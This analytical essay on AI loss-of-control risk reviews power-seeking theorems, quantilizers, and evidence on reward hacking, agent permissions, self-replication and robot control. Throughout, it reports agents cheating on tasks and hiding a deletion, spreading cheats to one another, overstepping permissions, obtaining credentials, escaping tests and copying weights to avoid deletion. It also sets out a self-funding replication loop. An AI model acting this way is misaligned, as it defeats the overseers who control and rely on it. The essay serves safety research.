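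Then, for most reward functions, an optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in *D* as in *D*′. If *D* also contains an outcome that has no copy in *D*′ and is best for some reward function, the reverse doesn't hold. It follows that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown when shutdown is a single state with no way out and the agent could otherwise reach several lasting outcomes. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's real score, make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, because a dead player can't reach any other outcome.

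They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to get what it wants from there:

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. E means the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose any of three end states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

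Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many different goals, which isn't the same as power over people. Seeking it isn't always optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small environment where one action leads to a power of 3/4 but is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, while another leads to a power of 2/3 and is optimal with a probability of 2/3.

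Turner and colleagues note that their result covers only optimal policies in finite environments. Even superhuman systems rarely act optimally in complicated environments, and in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole situation. The researchers conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power will disempower anyone else.

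### Goals that nobody draws at random

The 3/4 in the example comes from treating every assignment of rewards as equally likely. But developers train a system for some purpose, on data that people have selected, and they usually try to reward good behaviour. Bales and colleagues point out that the relevant subgoals are those that would help with the goals future systems actually have, and those goals may not be typical of all possible goals.

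Thorstad illustrates the objection with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Suppose designers replace the one shutdown state in the example above with 97 Dreamland end states. Then 97 of the 100 end states are in Dreamland, so the agent goes there with probability 97%. If the theorem is a good guide to real agents, they should be easy to make safe. A natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that 97 ways of counting sheep are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but it undermines the original argument, which relied on counting states.

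Thorstad also thinks training can make some values far more likely than others in an AI system, as upbringing does in a person. He compares the argument to one about a person who could either help an old lady across the street or rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of the person's values would favour some crime, but that doesn't mean a decent person was lucky not to become a criminal.

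The comparison seems right about random rearrangements, but it assumes that training works roughly as well as a decent upbringing. A system that learned its goals from examples could end up with goals that are far from random but still wrong in an important way. The theorem can't be used to estimate how likely that is, because it leaves out training.

Gallow grants the assumption of random goals and still reaches a much weaker conclusion than Bostrom did. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and spreads probability evenly, in a precise sense, over everything she might want. In any single choice between two acts, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. The 3/4 above is higher because staying on gives the agent a further choice. If chance, rather than the agent, picked one of the three end states, and the distribution of rewards were symmetric, staying on would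 be better than shutting down only half the time.

Gallow does find that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to make choices that allow for more choices later. But none of these biases is the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a 1-in-6 chance of killing her but offers her the same choice again if she survives. Most of the complete plans open to her begin with roulette, so if her desires are random and she sticks to her plans, she will probably play.

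One outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

### When power is worth its cost

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one position offers every lottery another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, as having more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to reach it.

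Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. An example with four possible outcomes, based on his proof, shows why. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

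Neither position gives an agent more power for every goal. An agent whose goal is to avoid one of the four outcomes should choose A, where it can do so for certain, over B, where its chance is 5/6. An agent whose goal is to reach one particular outcome should choose B, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

This problem mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Seeking such power serves almost every goal, unless the agent can already expect to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. In a world of many competing agents where none has a realistic chance of such power, the usefulness of power is much weaker evidence of what an agent will do. So whether a system's best plans involve taking control depends partly on what resources it has and how easily people could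 stop it.

Tarsney also notes that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggested, each has complete power over the topping. They come into conflict only if they want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney uses random goals to represent ignorance about what an agent wants, not to describe real systems. If power-seeking is a default tendency, developers need good reason to believe that training has removed it before they deploy a very capable system. He adds that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. That seems right, but the theorems don't establish that figure, which would have to come from evidence about training.

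All these results describe agents that consistently maximise something. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that useful AI systems will do this. She describes a spectrum from a thermostat to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. No real system has enough computation to maximise perfectly. Grace calls systems that push towards a goal without fully maximising it "pseudo-agents". A pseudo-agent might plan Walmart's business strategy very competently without considering whether to take over the government, because that isn't the kind of thing it learned to do.

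Grace also thinks economic pressure may not favour strict maximisers, because employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She questions whether small errors in an AI system's values would be disastrous. Someone drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators that learn from many photographs almost never do. Values learned from a lot of data may likewise be slightly off without missing anything essential.

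Grace wrote this in 2022, when it was more plausible that future AI systems would only turn an input into an output. Developers now sell agents that work towards a goal for hours, and much of their value comes from finding ways to reach it that nobody specified. That weakens the economic argument, although customers still want agents that follow the rules.

The argument from speed can withstand most of these objections because its second premise is only that *some* high-scoring plans reduce human control. The off-switch example is enough to make that plausible. The objections are much stronger against the claim that most advanced systems would choose such plans by default. The premise leads to an actual loss of control only if a system's objective fails to rule these plans out and its search is strong enough to find one.

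### Choosing among ordinary plans

If the danger comes from picking the very best plan, one remedy is to search less hard. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a precise way to do this in 2016, which she called a quantilizer. It works as follows:

1. Start with a source of ordinary plans, such as the plans that a human employee might come up with.
2. Rank the plans by their score.
3. Keep the best fraction *q* of them, for example the best 1%.
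4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to how often the ordinary source would produce it.

The advantage is a guarantee about harm that holds even if nobody knows what the harmful plans look like. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability that the ordinary source produces plan *a*, and let *c*(*a*) be the harm the plan would do, which is never negative. By discarding all but a fraction *q* of the plans, the quantilizer makes each remaining plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. Its expected harm is therefore at most

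Σ *c*(*a*) × *P*(*a*)/*q* = (1/*q*) × (expected harm of an ordinary plan)

In the complaints example, one ordinary plan in 1,000 exploits a loophole. A system that considers all 1,000 and picks the one with the highest score will choose the loophole every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% picks at random from the ten highest-scoring plans, so it chooses the loophole 10% of the time. That is 100 times the ordinary rate of 0.1%, the most the bound allows.

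Repeated sampling has a similar limit. If a system picks the best of *n* plans drawn independently from an ordinary source, no plan is more than *n* times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. This limit is reassuring when *n* is 10 but not when it is 10,000, because a rare harmful plan could then become up to 10,000 times as likely.

Quantilizers have serious drawbacks. If *q* is 1%, a typical choice is only about as good as the best of a hundred plans from the ordinary source, even though the system might have found a far better one. The bound is also useless if ordinary plans are already too dangerous, and it applies to each choice separately, so the risk can accumulate. If an ordinary plan has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, setting *q* to 1% can raise that chance to one in 10,000 per plan, or 63% over 10,000 independent plans. A company that wants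 better results than its competitors can always get them by making *q* a little smaller, which weakens the bound.

### Cheating by current agents

The best current evidence on whether AI systems exploit their objectives comes from tests of reward hacking, which Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* classifies as a loss-of-control risk. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched the tracker in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), puts each of 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still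 using and finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, the highest. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

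The nearly eighty-fold difference between models suggests that capability doesn't inevitably lead to cheating, and that developers' choices matter a great deal. But even at 0.8%, an agent that did 1,000 tasks a day would cheat about eight times a day if the rate carried over to ordinary work. The true rates may also be higher, because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating, as Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

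Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Each agent could see a shared record of its teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

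Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

In a large search, thousands of agents may share their findings, as they did in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. If one agent finds a loophole, the others can use it without having to find it themselves. Designers also can't rely on the majority to outvote an agent that exploits the loophole, because the majority may copy it.

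Training can reduce misbehaviour, but the kind of training matters. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested several kinds of training on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits.

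These results support Thorstad's view that training can make good values much more likely than they would be by chance. They also suggest that a developer could train away the misbehaviour it measures without reducing other kinds.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. InternetUA provides some evidence for this, noting that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

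Cheating shows that real objectives have loopholes and that capable agents exploit them, sometimes by overstepping limits they should respect. It can also slightly reduce human control, because people who rely on a test get false information about what the agent has done. But an agent can cheat without seeking power. Most cheats are shortcuts to finishing one task, and an agent that wants only to pass a test has no use for money or access afterwards. Even the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

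A power-seeking agent would take more access or money than its current task required, keep it for later, and do so across tasks with different goals. Researchers could test for this by offering agents resources they don't need and measuring how much task performance the agents give up to get them.

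## What access to computers, accounts and money adds

An AI system that can devise a plan may lack the means to carry it out, such as a server or a bank account, or permission to use them. The third premise of the argument from speed is that broad resources supply these means. Some resources also help a system get others, so it may end up with more than people gave it.

### Limits on what an agent can do

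Stix and colleagues advise policymakers to look at three factors outside the AI system: its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. Researchers don't yet agree on which abilities would let a system escape human control, but a company can decide today what to connect a system to.

Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of the account it uses to rent cloud computers. The risk depends partly on the deployment context, which is the agent's job and the place where it works. An agent that only reports monthly cloud costs poses less risk than one that keeps a hospital's records online, even if both use the same model. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if malfunctions would probably do severe harm, and if complexity or a lack of time to respond makes one failure likely to set off others.

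What the agent can do depends on its login, which might let it start computers, delete data and create accounts. Stix and colleagues point out that an agent that can create accounts and manage credentials can also allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. The company may permit less than the login allows. It might authorise the agent to run up to ten computers but forbid it to delete data or create accounts.

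A limit on what an agent may do can be a technical barrier or only an instruction. If the cloud provider's software rejects any request for an eleventh computer, the agent can't start one that way. If the company has merely written "no more than ten" in the agent's instructions, the limit holds only as long as the agent follows it. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted a whole database despite instructions not to modify the code, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

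Agents can also lose instructions. When the record of an agent's work gets too long, software usually replaces it with a summary, which may leave out a rule such as "confirm before acting". *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) refers to real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions that violated their users' explicit constraints.

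The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put it first among ten principles for managing agents, in a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Broad access is quicker to set up, because nobody has to work out in advance what the task will require. Agents may take the same shortcut. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, probably because that role would have done the job, and an automated check stopped it.

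### Computing power, credentials and network access

More computing power improves an AI system's search by letting it run more agents or letting each one reason for longer. The system might then use its greater capability to get still more computing power. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, describes this as a feedback loop that human adversaries don't have. A person doesn't become more intelligent by acquiring more computers. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, raising the caps on computing power in tests changes both the measured capability of agents and the apparent speed of progress.

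Once the loop has made many thousands of tries at a task, further tries usually add little. Computing power is also expensive. OpenAI's search for the Navier–Stokes proof cost millions of dollars, and most organisations would notice a bill of that size. The companies that rent out computing power can also demand payment details, cap a new customer's use and switch machines off.

A login credential, such as a password or an access key, lets a system act as the person or program it belongs to. Credentials may be the quickest route to other resources, because a single account can contain running computers, a payment method and keys to more accounts. Owners can limit the damage by restricting what each credential can be used for, making it expire quickly, requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions, and cancelling misused credentials. A company's list of what it has given an agent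 may understate what the agent can use. The OpenAI agents that left their test environment in July 2026 obtained credentials that nobody had given them.

Network access does little by itself, but an agent without it can't rent a computer, send a payment or email anyone. A sandbox can cut the connection entirely or allow only approved addresses. But many useful tasks need the network, and each exception made for them weakens the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because people have to configure each new capability.

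### Money and hired people

Money can buy most of the other resources. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets out how an agent might support itself and multiply:

1. The agent earns money online, for example by freelancing.
2. It pays for the model and the computers it runs on.
3. It saves what is left.
4. When it has saved enough, it rents another computer and starts a copy, which does the same.

An agent that earns *r* a week, costs *c* a week to run and costs *k* to copy can pay for a new copy every *k*/(*r* − *c*) weeks. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Suppose it kept earning that much, and cost $150 a week to run and $500 to copy (both costs are invented). It could pay for a copy after ten weeks, and if every copy did equally well, there would be 32 agents after 50 weeks. If it cost $210 a week to run, it would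 lose $10 a week and could not pay for any copies. Even a profitable agent's copies would soon compete with one another for the same readers.

The bookkeeping for such a loop doesn't take much intelligence. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026), a person starts one software agent, and its descendants pay for their own servers and multiply according to economic settings that each inherits from its parent. The researchers ran the code in replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market, before any full-scale live use. These replicas may leave out the complaints and fraud checks that a real customer would face.

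A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent make payments without a person approving each one, but administrators can still shut down the servers that the agent runs on. Some companies that offer these wallets advertise the agents as autonomous, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls a misconception.

The evidence on whether AI systems can earn money is better, because several now run real shops. In Project Vend, a Claude-based shopkeeper called Claudius ran vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic found that loss-making weeks largely disappeared after changes to the set-up, including giving Claudius customer-management software. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts how *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated another AI-run vending machine into giving away its whole stock.

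Andon Labs, which set up that machine, has since moved on to larger businesses. Its San Francisco store was losing money quickly in September 2026, according to the report that Slashdot summarises. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

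Human beginners often lose money on cafés too, and location and prices matter as much as management. Results from shops also understate what models can do, because models do their best work in software, where customers already pay a lot for what agents produce. That money goes to the people who own the accounts, so an agent that wanted to keep it would need its own account.

The San Francisco store also shows how an AI system can act through people. Luna, the agent that manages it, posted job listings, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and hired two full-time workers, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). Workers can lift boxes, visit offices and sign for deliveries, so an agent that can pay them doesn't need robots to affect the physical world.

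In August 2026, Luna, an AI store manager, decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that people reviewed the dismissal and carried it out. Luna's power over its staff therefore depended on Andon Labs. Hired people also have to be paid, can refuse tasks and may tell others what they have been asked to do. The more people an agent hires for a harmful plan, the more likely someone is to notice it.

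### Copies of itself

Copies let a system do more work at once and make it harder to stop, because shutting down one machine leaves the others running. The simpler way to copy an agent is to copy only its software and instructions, and have the copy keep using the developer's model over the internet. The developer can then stop every copy by closing the account. A fully independent copy needs enough specialised hardware to run the model, as well as the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight but which developers of closed models guard.

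RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, copying the model onto new computers, and staying there for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. In one type of task, a model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider. In another, it has to pass the identity checks that banks and payment companies require. The tests run in a sandbox and use simulated services where possible.

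The first five models tested could start cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with the identity checks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results over a longer period for 11 of the 20 task families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. Models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at copying themselves onto new computers and keeping their access.

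A system that averages 60% on separate replication tasks could have a much lower chance of replicating, because it would have to complete a whole sequence of them. If the sequence had four stages, with an independent 60% chance of success at each, the system would succeed 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of the time. Retrying would improve the odds, but failed attempts might also get the system detected. The UK AI Security Institute argues that a model probably can't replicate on its own unless it can do all the component tasks, and that even then it might not manage the whole sequence.

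Those results are more than a year old, and the institute had announced no newer replication test by late October 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a more recent experiment. Researchers set an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, to break into a series of test machines and copy itself onto each. It spread across four machines on three continents without help. Leading models completed the same kind of task considerably more often than Qwen did.

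This goes well beyond testing the steps one at a time, but the researchers chose simple targets. Qwen3.6-27B is also fairly small, and its weights are public. A leading closed model would first have to obtain its own weights and would then need far more hardware everywhere it copied itself.

Other studies are less clear. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares RepliBench with another 2025 experiment, by Pan and colleagues, and finds that their results conflict. Neither shows a system replicating for long against realistic obstacles, such as having to find resources while people try to detect it. *SOCK* (2025), another replication benchmark, found that models had trouble retaining information and making decisions with other agents. Luna's forgotten lateness policy suggests that memory was still a weakness in the summer of 2026.

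In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute knew of no evidence that models had tried to replicate themselves without being prompted. *Signals in the Noise* cites later tests in which models moved another model's weights to a different server to keep it from being deleted. It is hard to say how often models would do this outside a test. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 safety benchmarks for agents and found that most use sandboxes, and that the realism of the setting systematically affects how safe agents appear.

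### How much permission people give

The most detailed figures on permissions come from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Until recently, it asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file, though users could turn these prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent do everything without approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

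Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. That seems a reasonable way to supervise an agent if its mistakes can be undone.

Permission prompts may not restrain the agent much even when they are on. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of them, though they rejected 39% of overall plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

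Most of what agents ask to do is harmless, so a high approval rate could be correct. To test this, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid software testers and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers might have been more careful on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces the prompts. But so few testers refused that neither point is likely to explain the whole result.

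The product uses a second AI system, instead of the user, to review each action and decide whether to allow it. It blocked 89% of the same 1,053 dangerous commands and let through the other 116. Anthropic made it the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026.

The data on agents in general is more reassuring. Anthropic analysed nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, though that is still nearly 8,000 actions. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see what other safeguards its customers had in place. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version.

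Agents are also getting tools that do more. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the share of use that went to tools that make changes, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65%, according to a summary by Pico (2026), a blogger for a company that sells services for agents. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that new finance tools increasingly let agents carry out transactions as well as read and analyse data.

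### Does intelligence bring power?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that this debate pays too much attention to intelligence, when what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. Humans are powerful mostly because of their tools and institutions, which have changed enormously while human brains have hardly changed. An AI system's power likewise depends on what people connect it to.

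Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to want to see a system do well at less important decisions before letting it make important ones. In their view, a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at that stage, before it controlled anything important. For the remaining risks, they favour familiar controls such as least privilege, monitoring and fail-safes.

The opposing view is that a capable planner can gain more power than people first grant it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI to pay people, blackmail them or break into computers to get what it needs. Stix and colleagues are more cautious, but they think future systems may persuade people to grant them more affordances and permissions, or get around the limits in ways nobody can yet foresee. They also expect commercial and military competition to push people towards granting more, even without persuasion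 from the AI.

The AI-run businesses fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Andon Labs gave its agents premises, stock and staff, and by autumn 2026 neither the store nor the café was making money. RepliBench also supports their view, because identity checks stopped models that were otherwise good at obtaining resources. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

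Agents have repeatedly gone beyond what people gave them. Operator spent money without asking, Claude tried to take an administrator's role to read some bills, and OpenAI's test agents obtained credentials. Qwen3.6-27B started with one machine and ended up on four, although the researchers had told it to spread. These gains were small, and none shows an agent building up resources over months against people who want to stop it. But they do show that a list of permissions doesn't reliably limit what a system can do, especially where nothing enforces it.

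Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right that current AI systems get most of their power from people. Their expectation that people will grant it carefully seems much less well supported. The users who bypass permission checks in a quarter of Claude Code sessions may have good reason to trust the agent with a folder of code they can restore. But the testers who approved a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones had mostly stopped reading the commands, and hadn't concluded that the agent was reliable. If people start approving requests unread for company cloud accounts and payment systems, an AI system could get broad resources without having to outwit anyone.

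## What access to robots and machinery adds

An AI system with accounts and money still needs a person or a machine to do physical work. If it controlled robots, it could do some of that work without people, who may refuse or report what they were asked to do. How much this adds to the risk depends on how well AI models can control machines and how many they could access.

### How a model controls a robot

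Robotics companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind divide the work between two models, as Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Butter-Bench*. A language model acts as the planner and sets sub-tasks. A faster vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A robot clearing a table would work roughly like this:

1. The planner takes in a camera image and sets a sub-task, such as picking up the nearest cup.
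2. The VLA takes in the latest image and the sub-task, and produces numbers for where the gripper should go next and how it should turn.
3. Conventional software calculates the joint angles that would put the gripper there and sends commands to the motors.
4. The camera takes a new image, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the gripper holds the cup. The planner then sets the next sub-task.

Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces this arrangement to two Google projects. In 2022, SayCan used a language model to break tasks into steps. For example, cleaning up a spill began with getting a rag and going to the spill. But the model couldn't turn "pick up a rag" into movements. In 2023, Google researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, produced gripper positions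 directly, but its largest version gave only one to three commands a second.

Two commands a second is too slow for many robotic tasks. At that rate, a gripper moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres between commands, compared with one centimetre at 50 commands a second. It may knock over a cup before the model controlling it receives a new image.

General-purpose models have recently started to do the VLA's job as well. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can specify gripper positions without robot-specific training. With Astra in control, an arm costing about $150 painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). When Astra directly steered a four-legged walking robot at 50 commands a second, the robot kept going for only five seconds.

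Astra is slow because it reasons before each movement. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (数智前线, 2026) reports that one round of reasoning takes 18.56 seconds and that Astra took four hours and $55 to put pens in a holder. A BMW production line allows 37 seconds for loading a part. A large model like Astra can also supervise a faster one. When Astra reviewed the movements that a vision-language-action (VLA) model proposed, the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without retraining.

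### What robots still get wrong

Using a robot arm, GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 out of 20 trials, but it fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 out of 20. A camera gives enough information to place the block, because the arm can let go anywhere above the bowl. A puzzle piece that is slightly off-centre catches on the edge of the slot, so the arm has to adjust how hard and in which direction it pushes.

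Newer models are better at controlling robots. In Ember-0, a test run by the robotics company XDOF, a real two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The tasks include tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl and pulling a towel to bring a toy within reach. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to unfold a T-shirt, after other models had failed in all 143 valid trials. Robot models generally still do much worse with tools and soft objects than with simple grasping.

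*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, shows a similar jump across five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now rank first and second, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

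Playground projects that if progress continues at its pace since September, within a year the best system will complete about 90% of the hardest tasks in a prominent test on real robots, taking minutes and costing roughly $12 per task. The projection is bold because it rests on three months of data, and two unusually strong general-purpose models came out in that time. Still, people who rely on the clumsiness of today's robots for safety will probably have to reconsider soon.

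Long tasks remain hard for robots even when each step is easy, because a robot that can't recover from its mistakes will probably fail at some step. General-purpose models may have an advantage here, since 数智前线 lists correcting errors and handling unfamiliar scenes among Astra's strengths.

### Two experiments with general-purpose models

Butter-Bench tests only the planner. Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run store in San Francisco, used a small wheeled robot without arms, so the model just had to choose actions such as driving, taking a photo or sending a message. The tasks were parts of a butter delivery, such as finding the packages by the door, working out which bag contained the butter, and waiting until the recipient had taken it. Each model attempted six tasks five times. Three people who didn't know the tasks or layout beforehand also operated the robot with the same tools.

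On average, the people succeeded 95% of the time and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40% of the time. All the models failed every time at the task in which the recipient had left the place marked on the map. In another task, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, without waiting for anyone to take the butter. During testing, one model drove the robot up to some stairs to photograph them as a warning and went over the edge.

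Five attempts per task is very few, and the models are more than a year old. Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog show how much can change in less time than that. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other. Opus 4.1, the Claude model of the time, couldn't do the work by itself because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

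Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, report what happened when they gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved commands, but gave no other help. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the times were:

| | Total time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
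| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

These were mostly programming tasks, such as reading the robot's camera and laser sensor or tracking its path. Opus 4.7 failed to fetch the ball. It could position the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't guide it there with gentle corrections, which people had done with a hand-held controller. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably manage this with more time and better supporting software, because a colleague with more robotics experience had written a program that did.

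The success matters more for loss of control than the failure, because controlling an unfamiliar machine with a program is largely a software problem, and a model solved it in ten minutes. A system could therefore take over machines long before it had human dexterity, provided the machines already performed their tasks well.

### How many robots there are

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association. The number rose 9% in a year and has more than doubled in seven years. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, 59% of them in China.

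A typical industrial robot is an arm that stays in one place and repeats a programmed movement. Someone who took control of it could ruin products or injure a worker nearby, but couldn't send it anywhere. Companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. IFR classes 117,000 of these as transport and logistics robots, which can move around, though mostly inside warehouses and similar buildings.

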